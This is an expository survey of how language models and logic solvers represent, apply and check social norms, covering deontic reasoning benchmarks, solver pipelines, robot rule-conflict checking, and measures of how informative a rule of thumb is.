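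Newer models do much better at applying a single rule. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a classic psychological puzzle in which each card has a fact on each side. Given the rule "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", the solver has to turn over only the cards that could reveal a violation, which are "blood" and "no gloves". On 80 such problems, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 100% and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 98.8%, while the older Llama 3.3 70B scored 62.5%. The first two models scored about 30 and 39 percentage points lower on arbitrary rules about letters and numbers with the same logical form, so even their reasoning depends on the subject.

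*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up by the same research group, tested inferences on which formal logic and ordinary usage disagree. If a landlady tells her tenant, "You may use the blender or the washing machine", the tenant will conclude that using the blender is permitted. This inference is called free choice permission, and it is invalid in KD because P(b ∨ w) is true even if only the washing machine is permitted. Four reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, gave the everyday answer to such problems 36.3% of the time on average. Three ordinary models that were told to reason step by step did so 80.0% of the time. On Ross's paradox, the inference from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie", the reasoning models gave the everyday answer 12.5% of the time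 and the ordinary models 50.0%.

Logicians can't just add free choice to KD as a rule. If you may run the blender at noon, KD implies that you may run the blender or flood the building, and free choice would then imply that you may flood the building. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) calls this permission explosion and gives an example in which an obligation to pay a bill leads to a permission not to pay it. The models' formal answers are therefore defensible as logic, but they are still a problem for free-text norms because a machine that reads the landlady's sentence this way won't conclude that the tenant may use either appliance.

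Instructions only partly solve the problem. When the prompt asked for the everyday interpretation, gpt-oss-120b gave it in 48.9% of the disputed cases, up from 8.9%, whereas it followed formal logic 97.2% of the time when asked to. People trained in logic decided which answers counted as everyday ones, without surveying ordinary speakers. The follow-up also left out the step from "must" to "may", so it doesn't show whether newer models have become consistent on that step.

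Combining many rules remains harder than applying one. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems on American taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration and housing law. On the 35 hardest tax-calculation problems, the best results were 44.4% for OpenAI's o3, 44.0% for GPT-5.1 and 41.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These problems were chosen for their difficulty and also require arithmetic, and newer models have replaced all three. On the hard baggage problems, o3 scored 90.8% when it was given worked examples and wrote a program to apply the rules, so a long list of rules isn't always an obstacle.

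### Four logics on 103 problems

Another approach is to have a language model translate the norms and a solver combine them, in which case someone has to choose the logic. In January 2026, Farjami and colleagues compared four logics on 103 problems, 47 of them from medical ethics. Each problem has premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how one leads to the other. The procedure has four steps:

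1. A language model translates all three into the chosen logic.
2. A program checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises and explanation don't contradict each other.
3. A theorem prover tries to derive the conclusion.
4. If it fails, the language model sees where the proof broke down and revises the explanation, up to three times.

The table gives the share of problems for which the prover eventually accepted a proof. DeepSeek-V1 and GPT-4o did the translating.

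| Logic | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic, with no built-in operator for obligation | 39.81% | 42.72% |
| KD | 77.67% | 76.70% |
| Conditional obligation, based on a ranking of worlds | 51.46% | 60.19% |
| Carmo and Jones's logic of ideal and actual obligations | 74.76% | 61.17% |

KD's success is surprising, given how badly it handles violations and exceptions. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) uses KD's failure on Chisholm's paradox to motivate the move to conditional obligations. One likely reason for KD's success is that it is easier to write. GPT-4o made syntax errors in 1.9% of its KD translations, compared with 12.6% for the ranking-based logic and 5.8% for Carmo and Jones's. Also, 24 of the problems tested relations that are built into KD, such as the one between "must" and "may". First-order logic did best on everyday common sense,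 so the overall ranking depends partly on the mix of problems.

The scores don't measure how often the original explanation was valid, because the language model could add to it until the proof worked. In one problem, a patient who is severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises are that you should respect people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that you ought to give the treatment. The explanation is that the refusal wasn't an autonomous decision, so respect for autonomy is no longer a reason against treatment.

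Only Carmo and Jones's logic produced a proof, and it needed an extra sentence from GPT-4o. Under that sentence, the obligation to promote wellbeing by giving the treatment "takes precedence" when a refusal is not autonomous. The logic represented this as a conditional obligation, O(treat | refusal not autonomous). GPT-4o had thus added a norm for the case in which the two principles conflict, which the principles themselves lacked. The prover could confirm that the conclusion followed from this norm, but not that doctors or patients would accept the norm.

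## Checkability: testing cases and rule sets

Confirming that a verdict follows from a norm, as the theorem prover did for the feverish patient, is only one kind of check. A landlord may want to know whether a tenant's act complies with the building's norms, whether the norms are consistent with one another, or why a program reached the verdict it did. The formats handle these checks differently:

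| Check | Labels | Free text | Deontic logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the act comply? | Look up the description, or have a classifier predict its label | A reader or a language model judges whether the sentence covers the act | A solver derives the verdict from rules and facts |
| Are the norms consistent? | Only two labels on one description can clash | Someone compares the sentences | A solver searches for situations in which nobody could obey every rule |
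| Why this verdict? | The label contains no reason | The sentence gives a reason, but not the steps from it to the verdict | A proof lists the rules and facts it used |

### Testing an act against a norm

If an act such as "running a juicer at 5:20am" isn't in a labeled dataset, the only way to check a classifier's label for it is to ask people to judge the act.

With free text, a reader has to judge whether the norm covers the act. Language models can do this well once someone states the norm. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tests models on scenes in which someone makes an ambiguous request, such as "hand me the mug" when some mugs are clean and others dirty. Someone serving drinks presumably wants a clean mug, and someone washing up wants a dirty one. GPT-4.1 chose the expected object in 57.0% of scenes when given an ordinary description.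 Adding a formal description in Prolog, a logic programming language, raised this only to 59.6%, but adding a list of the norms as well raised it to 99.6%. The small gain from Prolog is unsurprising, because the formal description covered the mugs but not what people should do with them. The expected answers are also open to dispute, since only 31% to 65% of human responses, depending on the norm, picked the expected object and nothing else.

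A solver can check by a definite procedure whether an obligation follows from a formal rule and the facts of a case. Suppose the kitchen robot's user asks for a smoothie (u), it is night and someone nearby is asleep (s), and the user has no medical need (¬m). To test whether the robot is obliged not to run the blender (n), the solver looks for a way to make the rule and the facts true and n false. There isn't one, so n follows. The same test on the obligation to run the blender (r) does find a way to make r false, so r doesn't follow. Troquard and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, which means roughly that no known method is fast on every set of rules. This could matter for a large legal code, though it hardly matters for the kitchen robot.

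Anyone who repeats the test with the same rules and facts gets the same answer, but the facts have to come from somewhere else.

### A language model for the facts, a solver for the rules

In an experiment from August 2026, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, gave the job of finding the facts to a language model:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 translates a written policy into a logic program. It does this once per policy, and also writes a schema, which lists the facts the program needs, such as the weight of each bag.
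2. For each query, another language model fills in the schema. This model never sees the full policy.
3. Ordinary software turns the completed schema into logical statements.
4. A solver applies the rules to these statements, and the software converts the result into a fee or a verdict.

For comparison, the model from step 2 also answered the queries directly, with the whole policy in its prompt. Nair and colleagues then reworded every query in six ways, for example by adding distractions or misleading context, or by making the tone cheerful or frustrated. With GPT-OSS-120B as the model, the share of correct answers was:

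| Task | Direct | With solver | Direct, reworded | With solver, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Income tax | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Basketball player transactions | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Workplace conduct | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Airline fees suit this method because the facts are easy to identify and the rules are hard to apply. Rewording a case does little harm because a passenger's tone doesn't change facts such as the weight of a suitcase, and every step after the schema is deterministic. Even Granite-4.1 8B, a much smaller model, improved from 0.01 to 0.61.

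The perfect score on airline fees depended on an interpretation. For 94 of the 300 queries, the program allowed more than one total because the fee could depend on which bag counted as free. Nair and colleagues set the solver to choose the lowest total.

On income tax, all four models that Nair and colleagues tested scored 0.31 with the solver, and their scores were identical at each of three difficulty levels. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to misread the same queries. All four used the same translation of the tax rules, so most of the errors probably come from that translation. The team acknowledges that some of its translations have gaps.

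The workplace task is to class a message as safe or unsafe under a conduct policy. A rule against harassment, for example, might become:

harassing(message) → unsafe(message)

The solver's only step is trivial. The hard part is deciding whether "harassing" applies, which the language model has to do with or without a solver. Let *e* be the probability that the language model gets the facts right, and *a* the probability that it then applies the rules correctly. Its accuracy is roughly *e* × *a* without a solver and *e* with a perfect one. The airline scores fit an *e* near 1 and an *a* near 0.38, so a solver greatly improves accuracy. The workplace scores fit an *e* near 0.95 and an *a* near 1, which leaves the solver little to improve. Two of the other three language models did slightly worse on workplace conduct with the solver than without it.

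One workplace message was a reminder that using vape pens before meetings violates company policy. Granite responded to the keywords and missed that the writer was forbidding the behaviour, so the verdict changed from safe to unsafe. The solver couldn't correct this because it had only the completed schema, not the message.

The completed schema makes some errors easy to trace. Granite recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a US route, which made the fee $65 too low. Anyone can find this mistake by comparing the schema with the query. A reader can also find the entry that led to the vaping reminder being condemned. But if an entry concerns a joke that may or may not be harassing, comparing it with the message might not show whether the entry is correct.

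### When the model also writes the rules

The airline program worked partly because one translation served every query, so people could inspect it and correct it in advance. In the DeonticBench experiments of April 2026, Dou and colleagues instead had models write a new Prolog program for each case, containing both the relevant rules and the facts. They compared this with answering directly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from four of the strongest models on the hardest tax calculations and baggage problems:

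| Model | Tax, direct | Tax, program | Baggage, direct | Baggage, program | Baggage, program after seeing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 2.5 | 77.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |

Writing a program raised the three OpenAI models' scores on tax but halved Claude's. The tax scores have margins of error of about 15 percentage points, so the top three are effectively tied. On yes-or-no questions about tax, o3, GPT-5.1 and Claude all did better without a program. On baggage, every model needed worked examples before programs gave a large and consistent advantage.

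A solver will execute a program even if it encodes the wrong rule or the wrong facts. Dou and colleagues examined the hard cases that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 93% of the errors came from using the wrong rule. In tax calculations without examples, the most common error (52%) was encoding the wrong facts, such as someone's filing status. Some of the faulty programs failed to run, which warns the user of an error in a way that a wrong direct answer does not.

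In *DAR*, a follow-up from June 2026, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues put the law in a file that the model could search and let the model run calculations. With the set-up that worked best for the commercial models, accuracy on the hard tax problems rose from 30% to 60% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 54% to 69% for GPT-5.1. Dou and colleagues conclude that working as agents helps frontier models but harms weaker, openly available ones, such as Qwen3.5-35B, whose accuracy fell from 34% to 11%.

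Their full results are more mixed. With the tools, the openly available model Qwen3.5-397B rose from 53% to 77% on tax, the best score, but fell from 19% to zero on baggage. Runs longer than ten minutes counted as failures, and about a quarter of the open models' runs in this set-up timed out, so part of their decline may be due to speed. The GPT models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so their scores may understate what they could do. Settings clearly matter a great deal, since GPT-5.1's direct score on the hard baggage problems was 28% in April and 86% in June.

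An agent's log records which passages the agent opened and which calculations it ran. The log is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't prove that the answer follows from those passages.

### Testing a set of rules for conflicts

Labels on different descriptions never strictly contradict each other. A norm could draw a line between 12:15 and 12:30, so Delphi's different verdicts on drumming at those times look odd but are not strictly contradictory.

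Rules of thumb can contradict each other, but finding the contradictions is slow. The 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry 101 make about 43 billion pairs. Even comparing every pair would miss conflicts that arise only among three or more rules. Suppose one rule at a guest house tells staff to make each guest a drink with the blender or the juicer, a second bans the blender, and a third bans the juicer. Staff can obey any two of these rules, but not all three. A language model may notice such a conflict, but if it finds none, that doesn't prove there are none.

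For SLEEC rules, the "when … then … unless" rules that experts write for robots, a program can carry out the search. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate this with a robot that helps a person at home. Two of its rules are, in plain English:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
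- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user doesn't agree, in which case don't call for four minutes.

Suppose the user falls at noon and refuses help, so the robot mustn't call before 12:04. If the smoke alarm then sounds at 12:01, the robot has to call by 12:03, so it can't obey both rules. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which lets the robot call between 12:01 and 12:03.

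This repair removes the conflict, but it also weakens the user's refusal in every fall, even when there is no fire. Making a fire an exception to the ban would also have removed the conflict, while keeping the four minutes. The program can show that the rules conflict, but people have to decide which should give way.

Another test found a problem within the second rule. An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the rule treats her as having refused and forbids the call. Calinescu and colleagues added the condition that the user is responsive, so the robot must now be able to tell whether she is responsive, for example by asking if she is okay. The test could detect this problem only because someone had specified that the robot must be able to get help for an unresponsive person.

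Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, present a tool that looks for five kinds of fault:

| Fault | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Whenever the rule's trigger occurs, someone has to break a rule |
| Situational conflict | The trigger leads to an unavoidable breach in some situations |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule wouldn't allow any new behaviour |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules exclude something that the system should be able to do |
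| Insufficiency | The rules allow something that people have listed as undesirable |

The tool turns each of these into a question about satisfiability, meaning whether any course of events makes a set of formulas true together. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) proves that this works. Leaving out some background axioms, two of the results are:

- A rule r is in vacuous conflict if and only if Rules ∧ Trigger(r) is unsatisfiable.
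- A rule r is redundant if and only if (Rules without r) ∧ Violation(r) is unsatisfiable.

For example, "No blenders after 10pm" is redundant in a building that already has the rule "No kitchen appliances after 10pm", because anyone who breaks the blender rule also breaks the appliance rule.

Such faults are common even when experts write the rules. Kolyakov and colleagues found 40 faults in 233 rules written by eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a doctor. The experts had trouble reading the reports, which listed every sensor reading at every moment. A newer version lists only the readings that matter to the conflict. All four people who tried it solved problems faster, although it also completed their typing. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain each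 inconsistency in ordinary English. This makes the result easier to understand, but the reader has to trust the model's explanation.

Similar methods can test a robot's design before anyone builds it. In one design, the robot finished its current task before it dealt with emergencies. The program returned a counterexample that proves this design can break the rule and shows how. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls for help after five minutes, when the rule allows only four.

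### Norms that change

The results of testing a rule set are valid only until someone changes the rules. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* addresses this by resolving conflicts each time the machine evaluates a possible action, using whatever the person concerned has said so far.

Some of the conflicts are between norms that overlap only partly. In one test dialogue, a user called Plato forbids the machine to tell Socrates about his drink preferences, then says that it may share his preferences about juice. The permission is limited to juice but applies to any listener, so the two norms conflict over telling Socrates about juice. There the prohibition takes precedence, whichever norm came first. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the machine therefore replies that it can't say.

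The paper proves that its rules never make one act both permissible and impermissible in the same context. Under the default that suits private information, this holds because an act counts as impermissible exactly when the machine can't prove that it is permissible.

SocialBot, a program that uses these rules, gave the correct answer in all 1,536 test dialogues. The dialogues were artificial and covered only one kind of act, sharing a preference, and the researchers decided which answers were correct. The result is good evidence that SocialBot applies the rules as written, but weak evidence that the rules match what people mean, since Plato may well have intended his later permission to include Socrates.

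In another example, Karli allows the machine to share her medical records but tells it not to upset her husband. The rules settle the conflict, so the machine may share the records only when this won't upset him. The rules don't help it predict what will upset him.

### Norms that someone can enforce

Whoever enforces a norm needs evidence that someone broke it. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* makes this a requirement for the norms that a language model writes for a simulated society. A norm may refer only to roles, places and events that exist in the simulation. Evidence of a violation must come from lasting records that the enforcement procedure can inspect, not from something an agent could see only for a moment. For example, a restaurant that logs when its staff check in can use the log to enforce a rule about lateness. It couldn't enforce a rule that relied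 on colleagues' memories unless their testimony was stored.

Norms can read well and still fail this requirement. When a language model wrote a norm for each goal, the norms scored 83% for fluency, but none passed an automatic test of whether the society could enforce them. A method that searched for a workable combination of trigger, evidence and procedure before writing the norm passed 51% of the time. A version of this method without the language model's suggestions passed 77% of the time, but its norms were less readable. Simply prompting the model worked much better (62% passed) on tasks based on real policies, where the instructions specified what evidence the norm needed. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in matching a norm to the records.

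Requiring evidence can also change the norm. A block of flats might have a noise meter in its stairwell, but no record of who is asleep. "No noise above 50 decibels in the stairwell between 10pm and 7am" would be easy to enforce, but it would forbid running a loud blender when all the neighbours are away and allow a quieter one that wakes the baby next door.

### Whether a solver only moves the judgment

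A critic can object that a solver only moves judgment into the predicates. Once someone has declared a message harassing, nobody needs a solver to conclude that it breaks a rule against harassment. The workplace results support this objection, and people who build legal programs largely accept its premise. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes a program that decides whether a transaction is open to challenge under Dutch insolvency law. Its formal rules take "prejudice to creditors" as a yes-or-no input, which a separate routine sets by drawing on past cases. *Closing the Loop* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim for its system. For terms that need interpretation, the system can confirm that an argument covers every required step and that valid inferences connect the steps, but it can't confirm that the interpretation is right.

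The objection is much weaker where the rules are complicated and the predicates are simple. Reading a suitcase's weight takes no judgment, but GPT-OSS-120B got most airline fees wrong without the solver.

Moving a judgment from the overall verdict to a narrower question can also make it easier to examine. Two neighbours who disagree about "Is it all right to run the blender?" may find that they differ only on "Is anyone within earshot asleep?" *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) applies this approach in a system for judging online hate speech. A legal expert decides which parts of a rule need interpretation and writes guidance on each for a language model. If a court clarifies what counts as a threat to "public peace", the expert can update the guidance on that term without changing the rest.

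A solver can also show when a judgment makes no difference to the result. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a criminal law system that distinguishes robbery from snatch theft by how closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body. Nobody can measure this exactly, so the program tries several levels of adherence and returns a result for each. A photograph that shows a gap between the victim's waist and her handbag then rules out some of those levels.

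The same approach works for the blender. Suppose it is unclear whether a dozing neighbour counts as asleep. If a patient needs liquid food, the permission outranks the ban, so the tenant may run the blender either way. If no patient needs it, the verdict depends on whether dozing counts as sleep, and the program can report this instead of silently choosing a reading.

Past decisions can reduce how much judgment a new case requires. *Closing the Loop* discusses whether a bylaw barring vehicles from a park covers a motorized scooter. On the philosopher John Horty's account, earlier rulings establish which reasons outweigh others. Depending on that ordering, a court may be required to call the scooter a vehicle, be barred from doing so, or be free to choose. As rulings accumulate, courts are free to choose in fewer cases. This depends on someone making and recording rulings, as courts do, so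 it mostly doesn't apply to norms among neighbours.

The objection still leaves a practical risk, because a yes-or-no input hides how doubtful the judgment behind it was. If one language model rates a message as certainly harassing and another rates it as only slightly more likely harassing than not, both may enter *true*, and the two proofs will look equally conclusive. Anyone checking such a verdict should therefore read the message before the proof.

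## Whether a rule of thumb says more than a platitude

A reader of the message may find the verdict obvious without any rule. A norm statement that only repeats what she already thinks is a platitude for her. Let p(v | x) be the probability she gives to verdict v on case x, and p(v | x, r) the probability she gives it after also reading the norm statement r. If the two are equal for every verdict, she has learned nothing about the verdict from r. But r is a platitude only if she has also learned nothing else about the case, such as which of its features matters.

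By this definition, whether a statement is a platitude depends on the reader and the case. "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" is a platitude for a tenant who has lived behind thin walls all her life and is asked about a neighbour's blender at that hour. It may be news to a student who has just moved from a farmhouse, or to a five-year-old, the reader Social Chemistry 101 told its crowdworkers to imagine.

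### Three tests

Three questions help to identify platitudes: whether anyone would assert the opposite, whether removing the sentence changes the verdict, and whether the sentence separates some cases from others. The answers differ for the blender rule and for two examples from the instructions of Forbes and colleagues, "It is rude to be selfish" and "It is rude not to share your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother".

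The opposite of a rule has to be its plain denial, because hardly anyone would call running a blender at 5am *polite*, but many people, including bakers and people who live in detached houses, would say it isn't rude. Many older brothers would deny the rule about mac'n'cheese. It is harder to find someone who denies that it is bad manners to be selfish, because "selfish" is a thick term, and most speakers who call an act selfish are already condemning it. Ayn Rand called a book *The Virtue of Selfishness*, but she argued that the word properly means only concern with one's own interests.

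The agreement ratings in Social Chemistry 101 are a rough version of this test. The top rating is for statements that over 90% of people would accept, such as that it's bad to hurt your pets deliberately. A rule with this rating can still be useful in a particular case. Nearly everyone accepts that guests should thank their host, but a reminder could help a guest who is about to leave without doing so.

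The removal test compares readers' verdicts on a case with and without the sentence. Nearly everyone will say that a man who eats a whole cake his flatmates bought together has done wrong, even without being told that it is rude to be selfish. Most people who live in flats don't need the blender rule either. It is less obvious whether you may refuse your younger brother a forkful of mac'n'cheese, so the rule about that could change some readers' verdicts. The removal test therefore favours the mac'n'cheese rule, although it is the least useful of the three in other cases.

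The separation test corrects for this by using many cases. The mac'n'cheese rule distinguishes a younger brother from a stranger, but it doesn't cover a sister who wants some pizza. The blender rule separates 5am from noon. "It is rude to be selfish" separates selfish acts from all others, but the reader has to do most of the sorting herself by deciding which acts are selfish.

| Rule | Would anyone deny it? | Can removing it change the verdict? | Does it separate cases? |
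|---|---|---|---|
| "It is rude to be selfish" | Hardly anyone | Rarely | Only after the reader has judged which acts are selfish |
| "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" | Yes | For readers unused to close neighbours | Yes, by hour and appliance |
| "It is rude not to share your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother" | Yes | Yes, in its own case | Very few |

### The instruction to be neither vague nor specific

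Forbes and colleagues told their workers to balance vagueness against specificity. Their paper presents the rule about selfishness as one that applies to many situations, and the rule about mac'n'cheese as too specific. The detailed guidelines in the appendix draw the line in a different place. For the situation "Not tipping my cashier last Tuesday", they give three candidate rules:

- "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" fails because it is too specific.
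- "It's rude to be cheap" fails because it is too vague.
- "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores" passes.

"It's rude to be cheap" has the same form as "It is rude to be selfish", and "cheap" is the narrower word. By the appendix's standard, then, the paper's example of a good rule should fail. Forbes and colleagues admit that this requirement can be the hardest to assess because it is subjective.

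They also explain that a rule that is too specific usually repeats the situation with slight changes and adds a judgment. A rule that is too vague often describes a norm, but one so distantly connected to the situation that it can mislead. In the cashier example, someone who had only "It's rude to be cheap" to go on would probably condemn the customer, while the approved rule excuses him. The approved rule also passes all three tests. Some cashiers would deny it, a visitor from a country without tipping wouldn't know it, and it distinguishes shops from places where staff expect tips.

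*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) gives similar instructions to language models. Its prompt asks an AI agent to infer a culture's norms from its conversations and to record "only the abstract, portable rules". If the agent's reputation has fallen, it should name the expectation it breached, "never the breach itself". This guards against rules as specific as the one about mac'n'cheese, but the prompt has no warning against vague ones. An agent could comply by writing "Show respect for others", which would be of little help in its next conversation.

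### Measuring what a sentence adds

The tests so far give only yes-or-no answers. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) proposes a numerical measure for a related problem: how much new information a written reason adds to the answer it is supposed to explain. The measure compares the reason with a sentence that merely restates the case and the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

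Call the case x, the label y, the reason r and the restatement b. Two language models learn to predict the label. One of them, g′, gets only the restatement, while the other, g, gets the reason as well. The score is

REV(x, y, r) = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

where g[r, b](y) is the probability that g gives to the label y after reading r and b. A positive score means that the reason supports the label with something new. A score of zero means that it adds nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means that it doesn't support the label.

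With logarithms to base 2, the same calculation gives the information in a norm statement in bits. Suppose that the right verdict on a case is "rude". One reader gives this verdict a probability of 0.5 before she reads the rule and 0.9 afterwards. Another reader goes from 0.95 to 0.97. They gain:

- log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.15 + 1 = 0.85 bits
- log₂ 0.97 − log₂ 0.95 = −0.04 + 0.07 = 0.03 bits

The second reader was already almost certain, so even a sentence that made her completely certain would have added only 0.07 bits. A misleading sentence has a negative value. If the customer is in fact allowed to leave no tip, but "It's rude to be cheap" lowers a reader's probability of that from 0.7 to 0.4, its value to her is −0.81 bits.

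This measure is also finer than the removal test. If the rule raises the probability a reader gives to a verdict from 0.55 to 0.95, she reaches the same verdict with and without the rule, but she has gained 0.79 bits.

The blender rule scores poorly on REV when the case is the one it describes. If the case is "running a blender at 5am" and the label is "rude", the restatement is "Running a blender at 5am is rude." This is the rule in a different word order, so the rule's score should be about zero. "The neighbours are asleep and the walls are thin" could score higher. The blender rule can add information only about other cases, such as running a juicer at 5:20. "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" is an extreme example of the same defect, because it applies to hardly any other cases.

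Chen and colleagues tested REV on commonsense questions and on inferences from one sentence to another, but not on norms. On one set of commonsense questions, two older measures gave bare restatements high scores, while REV gave them low ones. REV also ranked four sources of reasons in the same order as crowdworkers did on a sample of 230 questions. The average REV score was 0.08 in a dataset where many of the human-written reasons followed a template such as "A implies B".

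A high score doesn't mean that the label is right. LaMDA's reasons scored higher on average than GPT-3's (0.99 against 0.92), although Google's LaMDA answered only 59% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 77%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV can give a high score to a reason for a wrong answer and doesn't measure whether the reason is true. Applied to norms, REV would measure how far a sentence moves a reader towards a verdict, even if no group of people accepts that verdict.

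### Reasons that leak the label

A reason can also raise the probability of a label by giving the label away. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *RORA* that REV is vulnerable to this, using yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written reasons, which listed the relevant facts, had an average REV score of −0.038, while the bare sentence "The answer is True" (or "False") scored 0.147. Adding that sentence to the human-written reasons raised their score to 0.145. In a further experiment, restating the question scored 0.436.

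Part of the problem is the restatement that REV uses for comparison. "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" already reveals that the answer is yes, so the model that reads it is like the reader who starts at 0.95, and good reasons can add almost nothing.

RORA, the alternative that Jiang and colleagues propose, has three steps:

1. A small model learns to predict the label from the reason alone, which reveals the words that give the label away.
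2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each of the possible labels.
3. The model that does the scoring trains on all the versions together, so it learns not to rely on the rewritten words.

With this method, the human-written facts scored 0.115, or 0.119 with the answer added, and the bare answer scored 0.038. RORA's scores for individual reasons correlated only modestly with human ratings, at 0.36, but this was a clear improvement on REV's 0.05.

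REV did much better on multiple-choice questions, where the human-written reasons scored 0.284 and the bare answer scored −0.010. But verdicts on norms are more like the yes-or-no questions, since they usually come from a short fixed list such as "acceptable" and "wrong".

Rules of thumb raise a further difficulty because each one contains a judgment by definition. If "rude" counts as a leak, removing it from "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" leaves no norm. Whether the word is a leak depends on how somebody matched the rule to the case. Suppose a caretaker looks up every house rule about noise before anyone has judged the juicer. If one of these rules contains the word "rude", he has learned something about the juicer. But if he has already decided that the juicer is rude and then looks for a matching rule, anyone who reads that rule learns only his verdict.

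### The evidence from 2020

The figures in Forbes and colleagues (2020) are only indirect evidence of whether rules of thumb are more informative than platitudes. Of their 292,000 rules, 260,000 have unique wording, but a platitude can be worded in many ways. For "I feel threatened by women prettier than me", the rules include "It's bad to feel threatened" and "It's normal to compare yourself with others." Both could be uninformative even if no other rule shares their wording.

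The relevance ratings are better evidence. People rated a rule's relevance to a situation from 1 to 3. Rules picked at random from the dataset averaged about 1.25, rules from the most similar situation in the training data averaged 2.00, and rules from the best model, T5, averaged 2.78. If most rules in the dataset were as general as "Be considerate", random ones would have seemed relevant to many situations, so their low average suggests that most are more specific.

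A relevant rule can still be a platitude. An example in *Histoires Morales* (2025), a French dataset for testing language models' moral choices, pairs the norm "It's bad to engage in credit card fraud" with a student who orders school books using stolen credit cards. The norm applies directly to the case, but few readers need it to judge the student.

Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether norms improve verdicts. For *Moral Stories*, they collected 12,000 short stories, each with a norm, a situation, a character's intention, and two ways to carry it out, one moral and one immoral. They trained a classifier, RoBERTa, to label single actions as moral or immoral, with or without the norm. To test it on unfamiliar norms, they grouped the norms by meaning and reserved the stories whose norms were least like any others. Accuracy on these stories rose from 0.84 to 0.92 when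 the classifier was also given the norm, halving the errors. On two other test sets, designed to make superficial cues less useful, it rose from 0.79 to 0.88 and from 0.80 to 0.87.

Part of this gain is built into the data, because the writers started from the norms. Each crowdworker chose one of three norms from Social Chemistry 101, then wrote one action that followed it and another that broke it. The label "immoral" therefore records that the writer meant to break that norm, not an independent verdict on the action. In one story, the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and in the action labelled immoral, James lets his border collie off her leash to run around. Plenty of people would see nothing wrong with that in an open field. A classifier given the norm only has to check whether the dog is on her leash.

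The writers also had to avoid loaded words such as "steal" and "assaulted" when describing actions. This kept the classifier from relying on those words, but it also made the actions harder to judge without the norm, so the norm could help more.

The stories also leak the moral label through the consequences of actions. When the classifier read these consequences too, its accuracy reached 0.99. Emelin and colleagues attribute this to the writers' habit of giving moral actions happy consequences and immoral ones unhappy consequences, which let the classifier rely on tone.

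The gain still shows that some of the norms were more informative than "Do the right thing", since the classifier could not have improved by reading norms like that. But the experiment mainly shows that the classifier could match an action to a norm already chosen for that action. A fairer experiment would use verdicts from people who hadn't seen the norm, and a norm chosen by someone who hadn't seen the verdicts.

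Emelin and colleagues also trained models to write norms for the stories, and found these less specific than the norms people wrote. The share of distinct word sequences was about 0.46 in the models' norms and 0.56 in the human ones. Those models are long out of date, but the prompt for "abstract, portable rules" could also lead current models to write less specific norms.

### Tests on current models

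Moral Stories is now too easy to measure much with the strongest models. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested GPT-5 on a sample of 400 stories, and it chose the better of the two actions 98.8% of the time. They didn't compare its choices with and without the norm.

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test, made up of about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The model has to classify a character's behaviour as acceptable or not, given either a specific rule of thumb, an abstract value and the name of a country, or only the country. In a story set in Egypt, Michael finishes everything on his plate to show that he enjoyed a friend's dinner. The value is respect and appreciation for the host's effort, which seems to make his behaviour acceptable. But the rule is that guests should leave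 a little food on the plate, so the correct answer is that it isn't acceptable.

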